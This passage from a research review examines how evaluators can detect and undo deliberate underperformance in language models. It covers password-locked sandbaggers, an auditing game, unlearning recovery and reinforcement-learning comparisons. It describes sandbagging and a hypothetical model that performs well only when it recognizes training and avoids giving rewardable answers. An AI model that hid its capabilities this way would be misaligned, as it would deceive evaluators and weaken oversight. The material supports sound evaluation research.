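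Poor demonstrations had a similar effect. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, an older, weaker model that often got them wrong, the copy outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password. Training on more examples did not bring it up to that score. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations that fine-tune a new model on an earlier model's answers, and they cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities as an example.

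As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model, which the locked models were already imitating. This should have changed nothing, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was strongest when training went on for four times as long. It was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, so it can't explain much of the recovery, but it shows that a score can rise a little after training on examples that contain no better answers than the model was already giving.

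### Unlocking one skill with examples of another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of what she wants to test. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning on 512 examples from one kind of problem and testing on the others. In mathematics, the gains carried over completely across topics and difficulty levels. On MMLU they usually carried over too, though how well depended on the subject. For a model locked on both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on examples of one also helped unlock the other.

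More surprisingly, this also happened when each kind of problem had its own password. The researchers tentatively suggest that "give the correct answer" is easier for the model to represent than "give the correct answer in biology", so training on biology revives correct answers generally. However, even before this training, the models with separate passwords did better than intended without a password and worse than intended with one. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models whose separate passwords work reliably.

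An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can tell a right answer from a wrong one can try reinforcement learning. In the simplest version they tried, the researchers had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this fifty times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but it did much worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves a MATH problem, so there were hardly any correct answers to reward. Similarly, when a model was locked to produce random text, reinforcement learning could not find good behavior to reinforce. The failure came from what the locked model tried, not from a lack of ability. A low score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if nearly all of its initial attempts were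 wrong.

### Hardened locks

These results depend on how the capability was hidden as well as on the method used to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they say the models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, a kind of activation edit, on models whose capabilities were hidden more or less securely. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built a hardened kind using circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce unwanted output.

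On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual capability of both kinds of model, while steering did not. On writing code, only fine-tuning revealed the hardened model's hidden capability. Combining methods tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune if they can.

The failure on code is the more useful result for judging prompt-based evaluations. An evaluator who could only prompt and steer the hardened model would have measured a low score on writing code, and agreement between the two methods would not have revealed that the score was wrong. The success on multiple choice is harder to generalize. A lock can interfere less with choosing one of four letters than with writing a whole program, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to unlock their models on MMLU.

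Other researchers have since reused both kinds of locked model. For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test a method of editing activations.

### An audit by people who did not know the answer

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding a capability or simply isn't very good. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that included both kinds of model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute organized it with colleagues from Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization.

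One group, the red team, prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. They came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text on a computer. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign and had no password lock. A second group, the blue team, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It could compare them with one honest model, the small Llama.

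At first the blue team could not train the models. It spent 160 person-hours, mostly reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and classified one of the five correctly. It gave each benign model a more than 90% probability of sandbagging, though the rules of the game probably encouraged it to exaggerate. It thought Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Prompting caused much of this. The blue team tried sixteen sets of standing instructions, including Bible passages and orders to do badly, on the theory that these would not improve an honest model's performance. But honest models sometimes did improve after reading irrelevant text, and Cedar gained less from the prompts than two honest models did. In a later analysis, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between the average gain on tasks where a model was sandbagging and on tasks where it was not.

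For Oak, prompting did give a useful hint. It raised the score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, while the password raised it by 13, so the recovery fraction was about 0.6. The blue team rightly suspected Oak on that test, but it was equally suspicious of several models with nothing to recover.

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune. It trained each model many times on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores across the tests rose by close to the amount it had been hiding, and the blue team became 96% confident that Cedar was a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

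After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose sharply. So training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the performance of both sandbaggers. This agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found on models a tenth the size.

Training on tasks other than hacking recovered the hidden hacking ability less reliably. Training on a single solved science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 of the 27 hidden points, so R was about 0.6. Training on reasoning puzzles or ordinary programming had no effect on Oak's hacking score. Training on one locked skill had easily unlocked others in the earlier experiments, but there the demonstrations came from subjects on which the model was underperforming. Oak was not underperforming on reasoning puzzles, so training on well-solved ones had no underperformance to correct.

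Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals fell to almost zero, but scores on most tests also fell, for both sandbagging and benign models. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, often with training examples much closer to the test. A helpful-only copy can therefore score too low, because removing refusals may leave other underperformance in place and may also damage skills that the test needs.

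### Why Oak scored above its password level

Oak is the clearest case of a method overshooting. Its locked score on the hacking exercises was 28%, and the password raised it to 41%, a gain of 13 points. Training on one demonstration raised it by 35 or 36 points (the paper gives both figures), to about 63%. The recovery fraction is therefore

R = 35 / 13 ≈ 2.7

or nearly 2.8 with the higher figure. Taylor and colleagues note that a gain this large could have misled the blue team about how much Oak was holding back. An auditor who treated the whole gain as withheld performance would have overestimated it almost threefold.

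A value above 1 means only that the copy beat the password score, not that the demonstration taught Oak to hack. The password score is a good measure of the model's true ability only if locking left that ability intact. Before the red team trained it, the original Llama scored 56% on the same exercises, 15 points higher than Oak scored with the password.

The most likely reason is that the red team's training damaged Oak as well as locking it. Fine-tuning seems to lower hacking scores easily. Baobab and Maple, which had no lock, each lost 11 points on these exercises when the red team trained them to have some harmless habits.

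The table estimates the size of this effect in four cases. It shows what R would be if an elicitation method only returned a model to its level before locking. Beren is a sandbagger from a practice round of the game, and ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | Locked | With password | Before locking | R if restored to level before locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 56% | 0.9 |
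| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 56% | 2.2 |
| Beren, ARC Challenge | 62% | 75% | 92% | 2.3 |

Cedar's password restores nearly all of the lost performance, so its recovery fraction means what it appears to mean. For Oak and Beren, a method could reach a recovery fraction of 2.2 or 2.3 without exceeding the model's original performance. This can explain most of Oak's overshoot. Of Oak's 35 points, 13 correspond to the lock and 15 to the apparent damage. The trained copy beat the original Llama by the remaining 7 points.

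Those last 7 points may not come from teaching either. The blue team trained for many rounds and kept the version that gained most on the test, which favours lucky results. If a model with a true success rate of 60% attempts each of the test's 78 exercises once, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so choosing the best of several versions could easily add 7 points. The original Llama may also have been able to score above 56% with better elicitation. Or the demonstration may have taught Oak something useful about this kind of exercise, such as how to format its commands, since many of its failures came from commands that the testing software could not read.

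Training the original Llama on the same demonstration would help distinguish these possibilities. If its score also rose to 63%, the extra points would be unrelated to the lock. They could still come from elicitation or from teaching, but an evaluator would know how large a gain to expect from a model that had not been locked.

The fraction is also unstable when the password makes only a small difference to the score. If the password had raised Oak's score by 20 points and the gain from training had stayed the same, R would have been 1.75. It is therefore better to report the scores along with R, including the score before locking.

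The 63% still measures what an attacker could do with Oak's weights, though luck in choosing the best version may have raised it. It is misleading only as a measure of what Oak could do before the training, or of how much capability was hidden.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

The benign models provide a more direct test of whether training inflates scores. They have no password and therefore no recovery fraction, so the relevant figure is how much their scores rose. Baobab's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 10 points after training on one demonstration. The small honest Llama's score on a set of reasoning puzzles also rose by 10 points, and it rose by the same amount when the blue team trained the model on a programming problem instead.

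That second result makes it unlikely that the Llama's gain came from learning how to solve the puzzles, because a solved programming problem contains very little information about them. More likely, the demonstration, whichever one was used, led the model to reason more carefully or to put its answers in a better form. This would be ordinary elicitation, since models with no deliberately hidden capability also often score below what they can do.

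In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, most models won or drew nearly every game after training on one winning game. Before training, Maple had won or drawn only 5% of its games. But the computer opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating its moves from the training game.

The same thing happened without any change to the weights. When the blue team put a successful game into Maple's prompt, its success rate rose from 5% to 48%. Maple had not been hiding an ability to play, but the team took the rise as strong evidence that it was sandbagging. The gain probably came partly from seeing how to enter moves correctly and partly from copying the moves.

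Holding some problems back for testing, the usual defence against this, would have failed here because every game was in effect the same problem. Testing against a different opponent, or one that varied its replies, would have shown whether the models could play. The score of nearly 100% accurately measured how often the trained copies beat this opponent, but it was poor evidence of how well they played tic-tac-toe in general, let alone of what the models knew before training.

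### Why restoring performance is easier than proving that it was withheld

To restore performance, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model scores below its true ability. She can train every model on good demonstrations and use the resulting scores without knowing why any of them rose. The same training may fix both sandbagging and awkward answer formats.

To prove sandbagging, an auditor has to know why a model's score rose, which the gain alone doesn't show. On GPQA Diamond, Cedar scored 8 points higher with the password, while Baobab, which had no lock, gained 10 points from training. An auditor shown a 10-point gain on that test would have had little reason to accuse one model rather than the other, and the blue team accused both of sandbagging.

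A large gain is better evidence of a hidden capability, but only to the extent that honest models rarely show one. Honest models improved enormously at tic-tac-toe, so a large gain there was almost no evidence of a hidden capability. An auditor therefore needs a control for each test, ideally the same training applied to a similar model known to be honest. The small Llama was not similar enough because it already did very well at tic-tac-toe, so the blue team could not learn from it how much a single demonstration could help a model that did badly.

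Comparing a model with its own earlier version would be more informative. When Taylor and colleagues compared each model's gain from prompts with that of its original version, the sandbaggers generally stood out. But an outside auditor seldom has an earlier version that is about as capable and known to be honest.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing underperformance by training on the relevant tests. They still want better detection methods, because a developer that doesn't know whether its models are sandbagging can't respond to the cause or check that training removed all of the underperformance. Training is also not always possible. Open-ended work such as research may have no reference answer to train on, and demonstrations from one model can disrupt another's reasoning.

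### Whether underperformance that arises by itself would be as easy to undo

Researchers hid all of the capabilities in these experiments, in most cases with a fairly small amount of extra training. One objection is that this hiding may be shallow and easy to undo with a little more training, while underperformance that arises in some other way could be deeper.

Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas another model might hide a capability for reasons that depend on its situation in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to perform well with the password, often after extra training on the task, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than in an ordinary model. They conclude that their results are weaker evidence about abilities that developers have merely failed to bring out than about deliberate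 sandbagging.

They tested part of the objection on very small models, with 18 million weights. These models learned to apply a series of simple functions to short strings of digits, and locking made half of the 32 functions do nothing. Some models learned all the functions first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Others learned with the lock in place from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, but that number was still small.

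So the objection is partly right, though the difference was modest, at least in this case. But a model trained with digit strings is very different from one that understands it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model pursuing its own aims might perform well whenever it recognized a training exercise and keep underperforming elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might avoid producing the good answers that the training would reward. The locked models in the auditing game and the earlier locked models had no such strategy.

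A model that has to work out when and how to underperform could also be easier to detect, because it may do this in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Cedar and Oak had the behavior trained into them and didn't need to think about it. Taylor and colleagues regard both possibilities as open. Their evidence comes from ten models and one blue team, and all of their sandbaggers started from the same Llama model.

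For choosing between elicitation methods, these experiments are more useful when a method fails than when it succeeds. If prompting can't recover a capability that researchers hid in a few days, there is little reason to trust it to recover one that is hidden more deeply. If a single demonstration recovers the capability, the method has passed only an easy test. An evaluator who then applies it to a real model and sees no improvement has learned only that the model isn't sandbagging in this fairly simple way.

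The objection that the locks were unrealistically weak does not apply to the findings on overshoot in the benign models, because Baobab and the small Llama had no lock. One demonstration raised each of their scores by 10 points. An evaluator who trains on a test should therefore expect some models that are not sandbagging to improve, regardless of how real sandbagging works.

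## Experiments on capabilities that training suppressed and further training brought back

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model permanently, for instance because it could help someone make a weapon. Training meant to do this, called unlearning, lowers the model's scores on the subject, but a little further training often raises them again. With password-locked models, the experimenters knew the ability was still in the weights because the password brought it out. An unlearned model has no password, so a recovered score doesn't show whether the unlearning only hid the knowledge or the further training taught it again.

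### A wrapper over an intact skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for suppressed skills in small networks whose workings they could inspect. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into weights, so they knew exactly what those networks computed. They trained others to count and locate symbols in strings generated from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the networks on a different task and examined what had happened to the original skill.

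Fine-tuning rarely altered the original skill. The network usually learned a small transformation of the skill's output, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could be enough to remove the wrapper, and the network then performed its old task again. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, could still recover the answers the original network would have given. Further training on part of the original data brought the skill back within a few steps.

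In one experiment, a network that could count one letter, say *a*, was trained to count another, say *b*. In the training strings, the *b*s always outnumbered the *a*s by the same amount. If that amount is 2, the network can get every training example right by counting the *a*s and adding 2, but it will then fail on any string where the difference isn't 2. Jain and colleagues call the old skill weakly relevant here, because a transformed version of it fits the training examples but not the task in general. A strongly relevant skill gives correct answers across the whole task once fine-tuning has adapted it. If the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising negative words is weakly relevant and recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant, since "definitely not bad" contains negative words but expresses approval.

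The distinction affects how to interpret a fine-tuned copy's score. If the test strings, like the training strings, always contain two more *b*s than *a*s, a copy that counts *a*s and adds 2 will get full marks, though neither it nor the original can count *b*s. Only a test on strings without this pattern would reveal the problem.

Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But they describe their definition of a capability as idealised and don't expect every skill of a large model to fit it. Their toy networks had a few cleanly separable skills, and ordinary fine-tuning only gave them another task, whereas unlearning methods try to destroy knowledge, some by scrambling the activations that carry it. The experiments on the toy networks show that a skill can survive while performance disappears and that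 a surviving skill can return quickly, but they don't show that a quick return always means the skill survived.

### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

Che and colleagues examined this on a larger scale. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding one publicly released model brought the total to 65. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25.

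They then tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back. Five searched for better prompts, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The table gives the scores of the original model and of the best version from five of the methods.

| Model | Before the attempts | Best result from prompts | Best result from changes to activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
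| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Tamper Attack Resistance was the most resistant to retraining, but it also removed most of the model's fluency, so Che and colleagues don't regard its resistance as remarkable. With the other methods, retraining restored much or all of the lost score. Che and colleagues describe the retraining as taking at most 16 steps on 128 examples, though their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400 examples.

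The first row of the table is a control, in which changing the original model's activations or weights raised its score by only one point. These changes therefore add little to the score of a model that already knows the subject, and a suppressed model that returns to 0.71 has reached the original's level.

The control cannot show where the returning knowledge came from. The original model could already recall the facts and answer multiple-choice questions, so training it on either again would hardly have changed its score. A model that had lost these abilities could have gained a great deal. Most of the retraining runs used biology papers, some from the same collection the researchers had used for unlearning. Those papers may have resupplied some of the knowledge the test covers.

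### How much the retraining could have resupplied

The small size of the retraining set makes this explanation less likely. In one run, Che and colleagues trained for a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, and the scores of models from six of the eight methods rose by more than 25 percentage points. The test has 1,273 questions, so a 25-point rise is about 320 more correct answers. The passages contained at most 33,000 tokens in total, so they are unlikely to have covered that many of the questions.

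But a model can gain many of those points without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. A suppressed model that rises from 25% to 50% may therefore have relearned only how to guess well. A return to 65% or 70% is harder to explain this way.

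Retraining on text unrelated to the subject gives better evidence that knowledge survived unlearning, because such text contains few relevant facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data can almost completely restore a model's pre-unlearning performance. They also found that simply rewording the questions, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Rewording a question supplies no new facts, so at least some of the knowledge must have remained.

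Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a similar result by Łucki and colleagues. Unlearning had reduced a model's accuracy on the biology test from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training the model on five samples from the material it was supposed to keep raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless argue that tests of this kind can teach a model what they are meant to measure. They used Phi-1.5, which could not have known anything about the 200 fictitious authors in a well-known set of questions because it was released before anyone had written them. They trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose significantly, though facts about one invented author should reveal nothing about another. The researchers attribute the rise to spurious correlations, accidental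 patterns in the questions that help a model pick the right answer.

Prompts can supply information too. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode the answers. That is weak evidence that an optimised prompt contains them, especially since the prompt search used fewer than ten questions. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the test itself, then used it to optimise a prompt on seven questions. That prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have passed on some of the answers, but it may also have brought out knowledge the original model already had, or helped it guess.

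A failure to recover knowledge is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues generally needed fewer examples to restore unlearned knowledge when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. An evaluator who retrained on a different format could mistake slow recovery for removal.

### Whether recovered scores give a cautious estimate

Che and colleagues propose using the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what untried prompts could bring out. Facts that fine-tuning resupplies matter less for this purpose because they only make the estimate more cautious.

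In their experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt methods on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then tried their own prompt attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Because fine-tuning fell short on the other five, or one model in thirteen, its results are not a guaranteed upper bound on what prompts can elicit. Nearly all of the 65 models are also successive versions from only eight training runs, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be.

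An evaluator who relied on retraining would also have slightly underestimated what a prompt could get from the original, unsuppressed model. The best prompt brought its score to 0.75, while no change to its activations or weights raised it above 0.71.

Che and colleagues also tested whether changes to activations or weights help predict the worst result that prompts can produce. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 with only other prompt attacks to 0.83 when these changes could be included. After the researchers accounted for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, gains on WMDP-Bio were mostly poor predictors of results on a different biology test from the Institute. A recovered score is therefore some evidence of how a model would do if the same questions were asked in other ways, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on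 other questions.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, design an experiment to distinguish recovering suppressed knowledge from teaching it again. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others. If accuracy returns on the facts left out of the retraining, the retraining can't have supplied them, so they must still have been in the weights.

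They explain removal with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from what they would have been had the true year been 1949. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model. Accuracy on the held-back facts approximates it, since high accuracy is possible only if the weights contain information about the answers.

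Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Three of their sets contained knowledge from pre-training: the years of major twentieth-century events, general exam questions grouped into separate subjects, and a version of the WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. In each case they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. They unlearned from ordinary prose and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that suppressing one format would not be enough. They measured the result as

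recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, even though the retraining included none of the tested facts. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means the retrained model scores about 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the retrained model has regained 28 of the 35 points that required knowledge, or 80%.

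A fourth set gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names with random years of birth, then made it unlearn them. After they retrained it on some of the birth years, the recovery rate for the others remained high with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations, but was below 35% with the other two unlearning methods. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the birth years. Its highest score was 31.2%, a little above guessing. If the original model could give nearly all the birth years before unlearning, a recovery rate below 35% is about what one would expect from a model that had never learned them.

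The low rate could mean that two of the methods had removed the birthdays, or that the test had missed them. Another experiment makes removal more likely. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover birthdays learned by fine-tuning when they are still in the model.

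Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training, citing the finding of Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning makes shallow changes. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, however. They recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from pre-training, because methods that look robust on fine-tuned facts may fail on it.

The design can fail to recover facts that remain in the model. A model could store each hidden fact in a separate part of its weights, so that uncovering one did nothing for the others. The design also doesn't work for skills such as programming and multiplication, where practice on some problems helps with the others.

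### Models that never had the knowledge

The most direct control is a model that never learned the subject. An evaluator can give it the same retraining as the suppressed model to see how much of the gain comes from new learning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that the gold standard in classical unlearning is comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, but that this is computationally infeasible for modern language models.

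O'Brien and colleagues came close to this standard with models of 6.9 billion weights, which are small enough to train repeatedly. They trained one on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and others on the same amount of text after removing documents related to dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to find the documents to remove, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pre-training runs.

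On the biology questions without obvious shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%. The gap is small partly because the unfiltered model was not very good either. The researchers therefore also tested the models without showing them the four options together, using the likelihood each model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models then scored no better than chance.

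The filtered models help test whether suppressed models recover because general text resupplies the missing biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, their scores on the dangerous topics didn't change. The same training quickly restored the scores of models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed by circuit-breaking, the technique that disrupts activations. WikiText evidently didn't contain the knowledge the test required, so the suppressed models must have kept it.

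The other explanation is that retraining only teaches the test format. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, again without the dangerous biology. The unfiltered model's score rose by 2.07 points and the filtered model's by 1.96. Practice with the format therefore added about two points whether or not the model had the knowledge. But both models had already been trained on many such questions, so one that had not might gain more.

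Training on text about the subject itself showed that teaching a model the knowledge is much harder than recovering it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the suppressed models in the same study could withstand. Che and colleagues retrained models on at most 400 passages of 512 tokens, or about 200,000 tokens. That is roughly 1/1,500 of the amount the filtered models resisted, though the two studies used different models and versions of the test.

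The comparison probably overstates how much training it takes to teach the tested facts alone. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much text, so a filtered model may also have lacked background that would have made the facts easier to learn. A suppressed model had learned that background in pre-training. Even so, a factor of ten within one study leaves a wide margin, so a suppressed model that recovers most of its score after a few hundred examples is very likely drawing on knowledge it already had.

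Slow recovery is weaker evidence of removal, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods and had to search more widely for suitable training settings. With the right settings, the model reached about the same accuracy as the original did after fine-tuning. An evaluator who tried only one setting could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

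### When a never-taught model's score rises

The filtered models also suggest that training can raise a score without revealing or teaching knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on false versions of the biology documents, expecting this to suppress the subject further, but the models' scores often rose. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more attentive to biological terms and therefore better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

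Editing the filtered models' activations was also surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues again suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice result might have reported that the edit had uncovered hidden knowledge, though the model had never had it.

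When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about it, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned. A high score with search tools is therefore weak evidence of what is in the weights, though it is the relevant score if users will have those tools.

Few evaluators will have a version of their model that was never taught the knowledge being tested. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still describes it as difficult to tell whether a model has forgotten something or only suppresses it during the test. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) could offer a better control. Its method confines the unwanted knowledge to designated weights during training so that a developer can later remove it. In experiments with a synthetic bilingual task and with biology from Wikipedia, the method gave a better balance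 than filtering between what the model lost and what it kept, and the removal withstood adversarial fine-tuning. If the method works on larger models, a single training run could provide both a model with the knowledge and a closely matched one without it.

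## The same models compared before and after ordinary training

Evaluators rarely have a matched model that never learned the subject, but they can often get an earlier version of the same model. Some developers publish base models, which have had only pre-training, and anyone can compare these with versions trained further. Nobody has hidden or removed a capability in these models, so the comparison shows what ordinary training does to a score.

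Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This training can more than double a base model's mathematics score. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, or only solves the same problems more often.

### Reliability and reach

A model that fails once may succeed on another attempt, because the program picks each word partly at random. Pass@k takes account of this. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

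pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@256, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts, is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If training raises the 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points and pass@256 by about half a point. The training has made the model reliable on a problem it could already solve. If the base model had solved the problem only once in a million attempts, pass@256 would have risen from about 0.03% to nearly 100%, and the training would have expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

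"Reach" here always means reach within some number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a score of zero at k = 256 does not show that it can't solve the problem. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so any model would solve everything if k were large enough. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a theoretical result that standard reinforcement learning cannot make a model produce outputs to which it initially gave zero probability, but this rules out very little in practice.

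The check fails when a model can easily guess the answer. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. Guessing is less effective on problems without options, but it can still succeed. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts each.

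Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out lucky guesses in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the best-known study of this kind. They removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these, and at least one chain of reasoning was sound for five of the six they could judge. For the trained model, it was four out of six. Their programming problems need less of this checking because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

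### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts.

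In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others and on the easier MATH500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
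| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 10% to 28% with training, but even after 450 steps it solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the base model did in 256 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the rise in accuracy might have concluded that the training had taught the model a good deal of mathematics.

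The fall in pass@256 is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms. In their results table, three of the trained models match or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the competition problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. The differences are mostly under two points. The table does support the claims that a large gain at pass@1 can come with almost no gain at pass@256, and that longer training makes pass@256 worse.

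The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of programming problems, the trained version solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

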